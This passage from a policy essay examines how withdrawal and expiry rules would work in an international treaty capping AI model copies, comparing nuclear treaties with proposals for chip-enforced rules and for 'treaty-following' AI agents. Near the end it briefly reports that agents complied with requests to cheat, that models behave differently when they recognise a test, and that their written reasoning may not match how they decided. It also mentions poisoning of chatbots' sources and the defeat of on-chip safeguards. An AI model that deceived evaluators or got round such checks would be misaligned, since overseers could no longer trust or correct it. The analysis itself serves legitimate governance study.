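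The NPT's first term of 25 years ended in 1995. Under Article X.2, its members then had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". Neither option would end the treaty at once, so a dissatisfied state could seek a limited extension but could not use the vote to abolish the treaty.

*The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes how members disagreed over making the treaty permanent. Many states without nuclear weapons, especially developing countries, were disappointed by the slow progress towards disarmament. They feared that a permanent treaty would let the five nuclear powers keep their arsenals for ever without having to answer for it. A series of fixed terms would have let them demand progress at each renewal.

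By the opening of the conference, supporters of indefinite extension had a bare majority, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. Delegates agreed that this would be legally sufficient but politically too weak. The treaty had limited means of verification and depended heavily on its members seeing it as legitimate. The minority could therefore bargain for more than its votes alone would have won.

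Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles. The principles called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests by September 1996, negotiations on material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. The Acronym Institute records that Arab states, led by Egypt, made their agreement depend on progress towards bringing every state into the NPT and dealing with Israel's nuclear programme. The conference responded with a resolution endorsing a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. It then extended the NPT without a vote because, according to its decision, "a majority exists" (United Nations, 1995).

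The supporters of permanence got it immediately, while the other states got mostly promises. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. There is still no treaty on material for bombs and no weapons-free zone in the Middle East. Later conferences agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and 22 actions in 2010. The 2015 conference could not agree on anything substantive, according to documents collected by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). This record fits the prediction that a promise of later concessions weakens once the other side has given up its leverage. But it does not prove the prediction, because the nuclear powers might have disarmed just as slowly under a treaty that came up for renewal.

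The NPT's indefinite extension saved it from periodic crises over its survival, but a permanent cap on copies would be harder to defend. A ban on acquiring nuclear weapons means much the same after 25 years, whereas a limit of one million copies could by then be meaningless or needlessly strict. States that gave up an expiry date would need another way to make their partners revise the number.

### The end of New START

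New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It entered into force in February 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. The treaty was to last ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The two countries extended it by the full five years in February 2021, a few days before the first term ran out. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) calls this a one-time option, so the treaty could not be extended again under the same clause.

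Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits voluntarily, as BusinessDay reported from the ministry's statement. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin proposed keeping to them for a year after the treaty expired. Liang (2026) writes in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Trump at first called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. In January 2026, Trump said, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

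The United States could let New START expire without withdrawing, giving notice or claiming that its supreme interests were in danger. The Trump administration had reasons to want different terms. The treaty did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, and it did not limit China's growing arsenal. Trump said he wanted a new and modernised treaty instead.

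A government may gain leverage by letting an agreement lapse if its rival fears the race that could follow. The evidence so far suggests that doing this gained the United States little. China refused to join disarmament talks, arguing that the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, should make cuts first. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) pointed out that China has less reason to accept limits because it has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have over 5,000 each. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that no negotiations on a successor treaty had begun.

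A week after the treaty expired, however, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the treaty's main limits as long as the United States did. States might also keep to an AI cap after the agreement behind it expires, but this would reassure them less, because a state can start extra copies far faster than it can build missiles.

China's role points to another difficulty for a cap on copies. A third country that acquired many chips after the United States and China had signed might refuse to join until it had caught up.

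### Rules written into the chips

A government can stall over a written treaty and keep its machines running. Aarne and Petrie consider an agreement in which security processors on AI chips enforce the rules. All the approvers, probably major states or blocs, would have to sign a software update to change the rules. Each update would last perhaps three months, and a chip would lock down if its owner did not install a new one in time.

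The expiry dates would stop a state from keeping old rules by ignoring an update. They would also make failed talks very damaging. Suppose a cap on copies worked this way and a lockdown would leave A with −6 and B with −2, because A's economy relied more on AI. The cap is still worth 20 in total, so an agreement would leave the two states 28 better off than a lockdown. Sharing that gain equally would give A 8 and B 12. The state with the more useful AI would have the weaker bargaining position, the reverse of what happens when a treaty expires and everyone can run what they like. But if A had secretly learned to disable the controls on its own chips, it could refuse to sign, and only B's chips would shut down.

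To prevent this kind of blackmail, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules if the full group could not agree on new ones. With three approvers, two could still withhold an extension and make demands of the third. If a single signature were enough, one state could agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. The signing devices might prevent this by numbering every update and producing only one for each period, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

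Giving every approver a veto protects each of them from rules designed to harm it, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. The alternative is to change the rules by supermajority. If a change required seven votes out of ten, a state would need four votes of its own to block it. (Aarne and Petrie's formula gives three, which is one too few.) Major powers would probably insist on enough votes to block changes, and the system would again resemble one with vetoes.

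Chips could also fall back on a permanent set of baseline rules instead of locking down. These rules might allow small computations and ordinary uses of approved models, but no advanced AI research. Under a cap on copies, the fallback might be 200,000 copies for each state, which would keep hospitals and power grids running while still giving both governments a reason to return to the talks. Aarne and Petrie expect baseline rules to be technically very difficult to implement in early versions of the chips.

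Their last option is a ratchet, which lets the rules become looser but never stricter. It would reassure a state that feared its rivals might later impose abusive restrictions, and it might suit governments that had imposed very strict rules after an AI disaster and wanted to relax them gradually. However, the parties could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger, and chip owners could refuse updates that repaired security flaws. A ratchet would work particularly badly for a cap on copies, because the parties could not lower the limit from one million to 100,000 if each copy became ten times as productive.

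### Does the MIRI draft have an exit plan?

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no expiry date, and its backers think the halt in AI development may need to last for decades. Some critics, who would rather let development continue slowly under strict controls, object that the draft provides no way to end its restrictions, though others disagree. These critics also argue that a halt would slow the research needed to make AI safe, because some of that research requires studying more capable models.

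Defenders reply that the draft's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can amend any part of the agreement, including the limits, if both agree. The amendment then takes effect for every party. The technical body can test newly trained models to see whether the limits still make sense, and all parties would meet every three years to review the agreement. If developers produced convincing evidence that a larger model was safe, the council could permit it. Defenders argue that people who have seen that evidence would make a better decision than anyone drafting a test today.

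Scher and colleagues suggest what the evidence might include: a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project. But these suggestions appear in the commentary and are not binding, so the draft has a procedure for lifting its limits but no relaxation condition. The critics' point about research also has some merit, since the halt could delay the successes that would justify ending it.

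The lack of an agreed test for relaxing the limits affects bargaining as well as safety. Either member of the council can block any change to the limits, which favours whichever country wants the halt to continue. But if leaving the agreement became attractive enough to the other country, it could threaten to leave unless the council relaxed the limits, regardless of the evidence on safety. A test agreed at the start would make such a demand easier to recognise and harder to justify. However, if the test later proved too easy, it could still commit both countries to relaxing the limits.

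## Making withdrawal unprofitable

A threat to leave an agreement is credible only if the party would gain by leaving. Drafters can therefore protect a cap by reducing what a party could expect outside the agreement, as well as by offering it more inside. The NPT does little to make leaving less attractive, and North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium when it left. Recent proposals for AI go much further. Some would take away a departing state's hardware, and others would build the rules into chips or AI agents.

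### What a departing state would lose

Like the NPT, Article XV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets any party withdraw on grounds of extraordinary events, but the party must give twelve months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the inspections.

The article adds duties that go beyond any withdrawal clause its drafters could readily find. During the twelve months, the departing state must help certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad, to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable under supervision. After withdrawal, it still faces "protective actions" if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes, which are normally used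 only after measures such as sanctions have failed.

Applying this to a cap on copies is an inference, but an example shows how it would change incentives. Suppose A is allowed to run one million copies and has hardware for ten million. Each extra copy would earn A $10,000 a year more than the spare chips earn now. If A withdrew and kept its hardware, it would gain $90 billion a year. If it had to surrender the hardware, it would lose the $10 billion a year that its permitted copies earn, as well as the income from its other chips.

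Surrendering chips also has an advantage over a fixed penalty, because a state without chips gains nothing from better software. Sanctions costing $100 billion a year would deter A at signing. But if software efficiency tripled within a year, the same chips could run 29 million extra copies worth $290 billion, and the sanctions would no longer be enough.

But a government that leaves in order to run more copies will not want to hand over its chips. It would have a clear legal duty to do so, because it remains a party until the notice period ends. The article also has departing states acknowledge that cooperating helps the others avoid using protective actions, which implies that the others may use them against a state that refuses.

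Other parts of the draft are meant to limit the problem before anyone gives notice. The Executive Council may cap annual chip production, so that no party can stockpile chips and then leave. Chip sales between members are presumed to be approved, but sales of chip-making equipment are not. Chips last only a few years, but a country that joined, built up a chip industry and then withdrew could keep making them for many years.

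The exact terms are not worth reading much into. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins by saying that its writers are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law". They call many of their numbers guesses. That version also required twelve months' notice of withdrawal. In the later one, Scher and colleagues justify the figure only by saying that it gives ample time for the dismantling, and note that the Outer Space Treaty also requires a year.

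### How long should notice be?

| Agreement or proposal | Notice period | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Statement of reasons to the Security Council |
| Finke's proposed AI agreement | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | A state at war stays bound until the conflict ends |
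| Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months | Surrender or disabling of AI hardware |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | One party's notice ended the treaty for all |

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has the strictest exit of the nuclear agreements in the table. By Finke's count it has 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons or has tried to leave. This shows that states will accept a hard exit from a ban on something they do not have, but it is much weaker evidence about states that would be giving up a large advantage. A cap on copies could borrow the treaty's wartime rule, which Article XV lacks. The rule would bind a party just when extra copies were most useful to its armed forces.

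The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the warships of five powers, required two years' notice to withdraw. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936. The long notice period did not save the treaty, but it gave the other navies two years' warning.

Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. Construction can take as little as four months. A member that sees it begin should be able to leave before the outsider catches up, so the notice period must not be longer than the construction. Only about 28% of a sample of 86 international agreements have a notice period shorter than four months.

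Finke and Article XV use notice for opposite purposes. Finke sets a maximum period to protect a member that needs to get out, while the twelve months in Article XV work as a minimum, which protects the members who stay and gives inspectors time to remove the hardware. These aims would conflict badly under a cap on copies. An outsider that already had the chips could start millions of copies within hours, so by Finke's reasoning members should have to give almost no notice. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

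### A year's warning about ten million copies

Notice helps the remaining parties only if they can use the time. If B has no spare hardware, a year's notice lets it build some. The year helps less when both sides already have large reserves, because A can start its extra copies on the day its membership ends, and B can respond the same day whether it had a year's warning or a week's.

Waiting out the notice period may even favour A. With efficiency tripling each year, the hardware A used to run ten million copies could run 30 million by the time it left, or 99 million if A also kept buying chips at the pace of the world market. A longer notice period therefore leads to a larger breakout, unless A's capacity shrinks in the meantime.

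Plain notice would also let A threaten to withdraw again and again without leaving. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect, so A could give notice every January, revoke it in December and start again. For much of each year A would be only a few months from lawful exit, having given up nothing, and B would have to negotiate under that threat. Under Article XV each notice would start the dismantling, so A could not bluff at little loss to itself.

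Removing capacity therefore matters more than lengthening the notice period. It also looks practical, at least for chips that inspectors know about. The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site gives every party 120 days to gather its large clusters into declared facilities, and requires it to update a register of them at least every 90 days. Inspectors would therefore start the notice period with a list of what had to be removed.

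A cap on copies might not need to require the surrender of all hardware. A could keep enough to run the million copies it was allowed as a member and surrender the rest. Leaving would then bring no immediate gain, but if the number of copies the same hardware can run triples each year, A would be running three million after a year. Full surrender prevents that growth, but it leaves a departing state far worse off than a member, which makes it much harder to get anyone to sign.

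### Would the United States or China sign?

Strict exit terms make a treaty less attractive to join because they weaken the insurance that an exit clause provides. In the earlier example, A saw a one-in-five chance that it would need to leave, and joining was worth 7 to it if it would lose only 5 by leaving. If A must give up its chips to leave and loses 45, joining is worth −1, and A stays out.

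The problem is most serious for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would be putting a large part of their economies at stake, whereas West Germany and Italy hesitated over a treaty that would have let them leave with everything they owned. Strict terms may also push a dissatisfied member towards cheating. Finke warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, and that a smaller loss of sovereignty is enough to prompt this when nobody can switch off the state's chips.

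Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist today. They expect that to change if governments come to believe that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, because each government would then want it to be hard for its rivals to leave and would accept the same constraint on itself. They also sketch a gradual route, in which the two powers start with declarations, hotlines and information exchanges before agreeing to any binding limits.

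The later version of the agreement already makes concessions to great powers. In the earlier version, a council of 15 states could approve a surprise inspection by majority vote. The later version starts with a council of two, the United States and China, and requires consensus. That should make it easier for both to sign, but each could block a surprise inspection of itself. Each would also sit on the body that approves where a departing member's chips go, and Article XV makes no exception for a departing council member.

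The argument from extinction does not apply well to a cap on copies. A government might accept a very harsh exit clause to prevent superintelligence but refuse the same clause if it only stopped a rival from running more copies of a model both sides considered safe.

### Enforcement between nuclear powers

If a departing state kept its chips, the others would have to decide whether to take them by force. The draft lets any party act on its own judgement if the action is necessary and proportionate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. China could therefore strike American data centres, or the United States could strike Chinese ones, and claim the treaty's authority. Neither could be sure of avoiding a nuclear reply, whereas Israel and the United States could bomb Iran's enrichment plants without that risk.

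The draft requires an attacking state to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians, and end the action once the threat has gone. Parties also promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action or treat it as aggression. But a state that had completed its withdrawal would no longer be bound by that promise, so the main protection against escalation would lapse in the case Article XV addresses.

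Scher and colleagues reply that states already attack programmes they fear, whatever treaties say, and that explicit rules make the consequences clearer and abuse harder. They treat force as a last resort, meant mainly to deter. Deterrence may work if both governments believe that superintelligence would destroy them both. Nine million extra copies of a familiar model would not look like that kind of threat, so a president willing to risk war over superintelligence might not risk it over the copies, and a departing state would know this.

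Some methods of enforcement would not require missiles. Scher and colleagues suggest in their notes, though not in the draft, that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters, which would let either country permanently shut down the other's. The parties could also place important AI hardware in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

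Both ideas make the penalty available before anyone withdraws, but they create new dangers. A switch that can punish withdrawal can also disable a rival that has done nothing wrong, and in a crisis each side might want to use its switch first. This danger is smaller if A's switch still works after A's own chips are disabled, because B could then expect immediate retaliation. If C hosted hardware for a million copies from each side, it could seize all of it and become an AI power itself. Hosting would also put A's model weights on foreign soil, where a thief would need to copy them only once. And neither side would send abroad the chips its armed forces rely on.

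### Chips that enforce the rules

The security processors that Aarne and Petrie propose could hold a state to an agreement without an attack. In a *verification-based* agreement, the chips only report their past activity, so a state that leaves can immediately use all its computing power. Aarne and Petrie warn that the previously unused capacity could then start an extremely rapid and dangerous race. In a *ruleset-based* agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and no single state can rewrite their rules.

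Under a ruleset, A could announce its withdrawal, but its chips would still enforce the cap. To escape the cap, A would have to make new chips without the processors, which would take long enough for others to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could also spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. Leaving would become gradual even if the withdrawal clause required only a day's notice.

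Whether a state gains from withdrawing depends on whether it can defeat the safeguards on processors in its own buildings. Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc design the protective casing for the other's chips, since each then has a reason to make it hard to open. Inspectors would also test perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 sabotaged chips into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. For 10,000 chips the chance would be above 99.99%, though inspectors would still have to recognise the sabotage.

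Those tests would not catch tampering after delivery. Physical tampering is slow because it has to be done chip by chip, but a software flaw could remove the cap from a huge number of chips at once. A state that found such a flaw could run as many copies as its hardware allowed while its rival's chips were still capped. If all parties had to approve new rules, that state could also keep its rival bound by withholding its signature. If the agreement relied on verification alone, the rival could abandon the cap as soon as it noticed the breach.

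In Aarne and Petrie's model, suppose winning is worth 2, cooperating is worth 1 and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1. If quick detection holds a defector's chance of winning to 0.55, defecting has an expected value of 0.99, slightly less than cooperating. If a software flaw raises that chance to 0.8, the expected value rises to 1.44. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification would probably be more stable overall, except where a few hours of rule-breaking could be decisive, which they do not find plausible at present.

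A cap on copies comes closer to that exception than a limit on training does, because a large training run takes weeks or months, while copies start in hours. With large enough reserves, a violator could gain months' worth of extra work from even a few days' delay in responding. Larger reserves therefore strengthen the case for enforced rules. Old chips without the processors would weaken those rules at first, since they would stay in use for several years.

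Chips could also need an operating licence that is renewed regularly. Aarne and Petrie point out that a government might claim to have lost chips that it had actually moved to a secret site. Refusing to renew the missing chips' licences would make them useless wherever they were.

Whether licences deter withdrawal depends on who issues them. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so that no state could shut down a rival's chips unless all the others agreed. But a major state that withdrew could license its own chips. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which several parties must approve, which would penalise withdrawal by any state but would also let a few governments switch off an innocent state's chips. If three of five licensing states had to sign, A would need the support of two others both to withdraw safely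 and to be protected from abuse.

### A coalition that controls the chip supply

Departing states would also need to replace ageing chips. In an essay on LessWrong, MIRI argues that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies could deny replacements to anyone outside it. The supply chain has well-known bottlenecks in chip design and manufacture, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the special memory that AI chips need. The coalition would also check that outsiders were not using its chips over the internet for forbidden work.

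Members would get access to shared computing for approved uses, and poorer members would get help paying for monitoring. Outsiders could face sanctions and import bans on their AI services. Under these terms, a medium-sized country that buys all its chips abroad would probably lose more than it gained by leaving, even without Article XV.

MIRI expects the stock of useful chips outside the coalition to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete. Under a cap on copies, better software could more than make up for the loss. Suppose A leaves with enough hardware to run ten million copies, a quarter of its chips fail each year, and software efficiency triples each year. A's capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, to about 51 million copies after two years. A supply ban would slow A's growth relative to countries that kept buying chips, but it would not bring A back under the cap. This is another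 reason to remove the hardware a state already has.

The coalition would be much weaker against its own leading members. If the United States left, it would take the companies that design most of the world's AI chips with it, and it could pressure allies that make the rest. If China left, it could fall back on its own chip industry. MIRI describes China's progress in copying the supply chain as slow, but each year of progress would make it easier for China to leave.

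MIRI also acknowledges that one departure could lead to others. If a state raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would probably try to sabotage the project. But if they had chips and doubted they could stop the project, they might abandon the agreement and race too. The essay's main answer is to make such an attempt look hopeless before it starts, through monitoring, supply controls and the threat of disruption. This answer is more convincing for a country with few chips than for a founding member with millions.

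### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

A government that wanted to exceed a cap would need people to help it, and some might refuse or tell the press. AI agents could remove that obstacle. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, cites experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. It proposes that states agree to use agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty.

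In the article's simplest design, the agent reasons in writing before it accepts a goal or takes a step. It looks for treaty provisions that the step might breach and works out what they plausibly mean. If the text is unclear, it consults rulings by a body the parties have set up. It then estimates how likely a breach is and refuses if the risk is higher than the treaty allows. For example, an agent managing A's data centres would decline an order to start 300,000 copies in an undeclared building.

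The design would do less against lawful withdrawal. Once A's notice had run out, the treaty would no longer forbid extra copies, and the same agent could start nine million of them without violating it. During the notice period, the agent could still help by refusing to hide chips that A had to surrender. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open when and how such treaties should allow withdrawal.

A cap on copies also suits these agents badly. The article warns that when many agents work together, each may judge its own step lawful even though the combined result is not. If 200,000 agents each started ten helpers, no single agent would have done anything remarkable, but A would have two million extra copies. The agents would need a reliable running total of copies, and whoever controlled that total could deceive them all.

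The harder problem is proving that B's agents follow the treaty and will continue to. B could keep a second set of agents without the constraint, or retrain the first. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and their written reasoning does not always reflect how they reached a decision. An opponent might also corrupt the sources the agents consult. The article cites a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models, and tests in which leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time.

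In reply, *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that inspectors could check that a model's weights match an approved version, and that agents could connect regularly to a certified server that audits their legal judgements. The paper accepts that agents are still too unreliable for this scheme and presents it as a plan for more capable ones. Even with better agents, these checks would require much the same access to data centres as counting copies directly. Treaty-following agents would be most useful where inspectors already had that access and the remaining worry was what officials might order.

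### If the rules turn out to be wrong

All of these tools would make a bad rule harder to escape. A cap that seemed prudent at signing might later hold back medical research for no gain in safety, or favour one country because of how copies are counted. Under an ordinary treaty, the threat of withdrawal puts pressure on the other parties to fix such a mistake. If a state would lose its hardware by leaving, that pressure disappears, and whichever party benefits from the mistake can refuse to fix it.

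Proponents answer mainly with procedures for revision, such as the council's power to amend Scher and colleagues' draft and the signed updates for Aarne and Petrie's chips. For AI agents, *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a court or arbitration body whose interpretations could develop over time, so that agents would not stay tied to a text fixed at one time. The body could also rule on hypothetical cases before agents encountered them. The article acknowledges that such a body might drift from what the states intended and so give them a reason to leave.

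These procedures work only if the parties that like the current rule are willing to use them. An agreed test for raising the limit, like the one Finke proposes, would reduce that dependence. Drafters could also tie the penalty for leaving to how up to date the rules are. For example, a departing state might keep more of its hardware if the parties had failed to review the cap for five years. The party that preferred the existing cap would then have something to lose by blocking a review, though its rival would have a new reason to let the talks fail.
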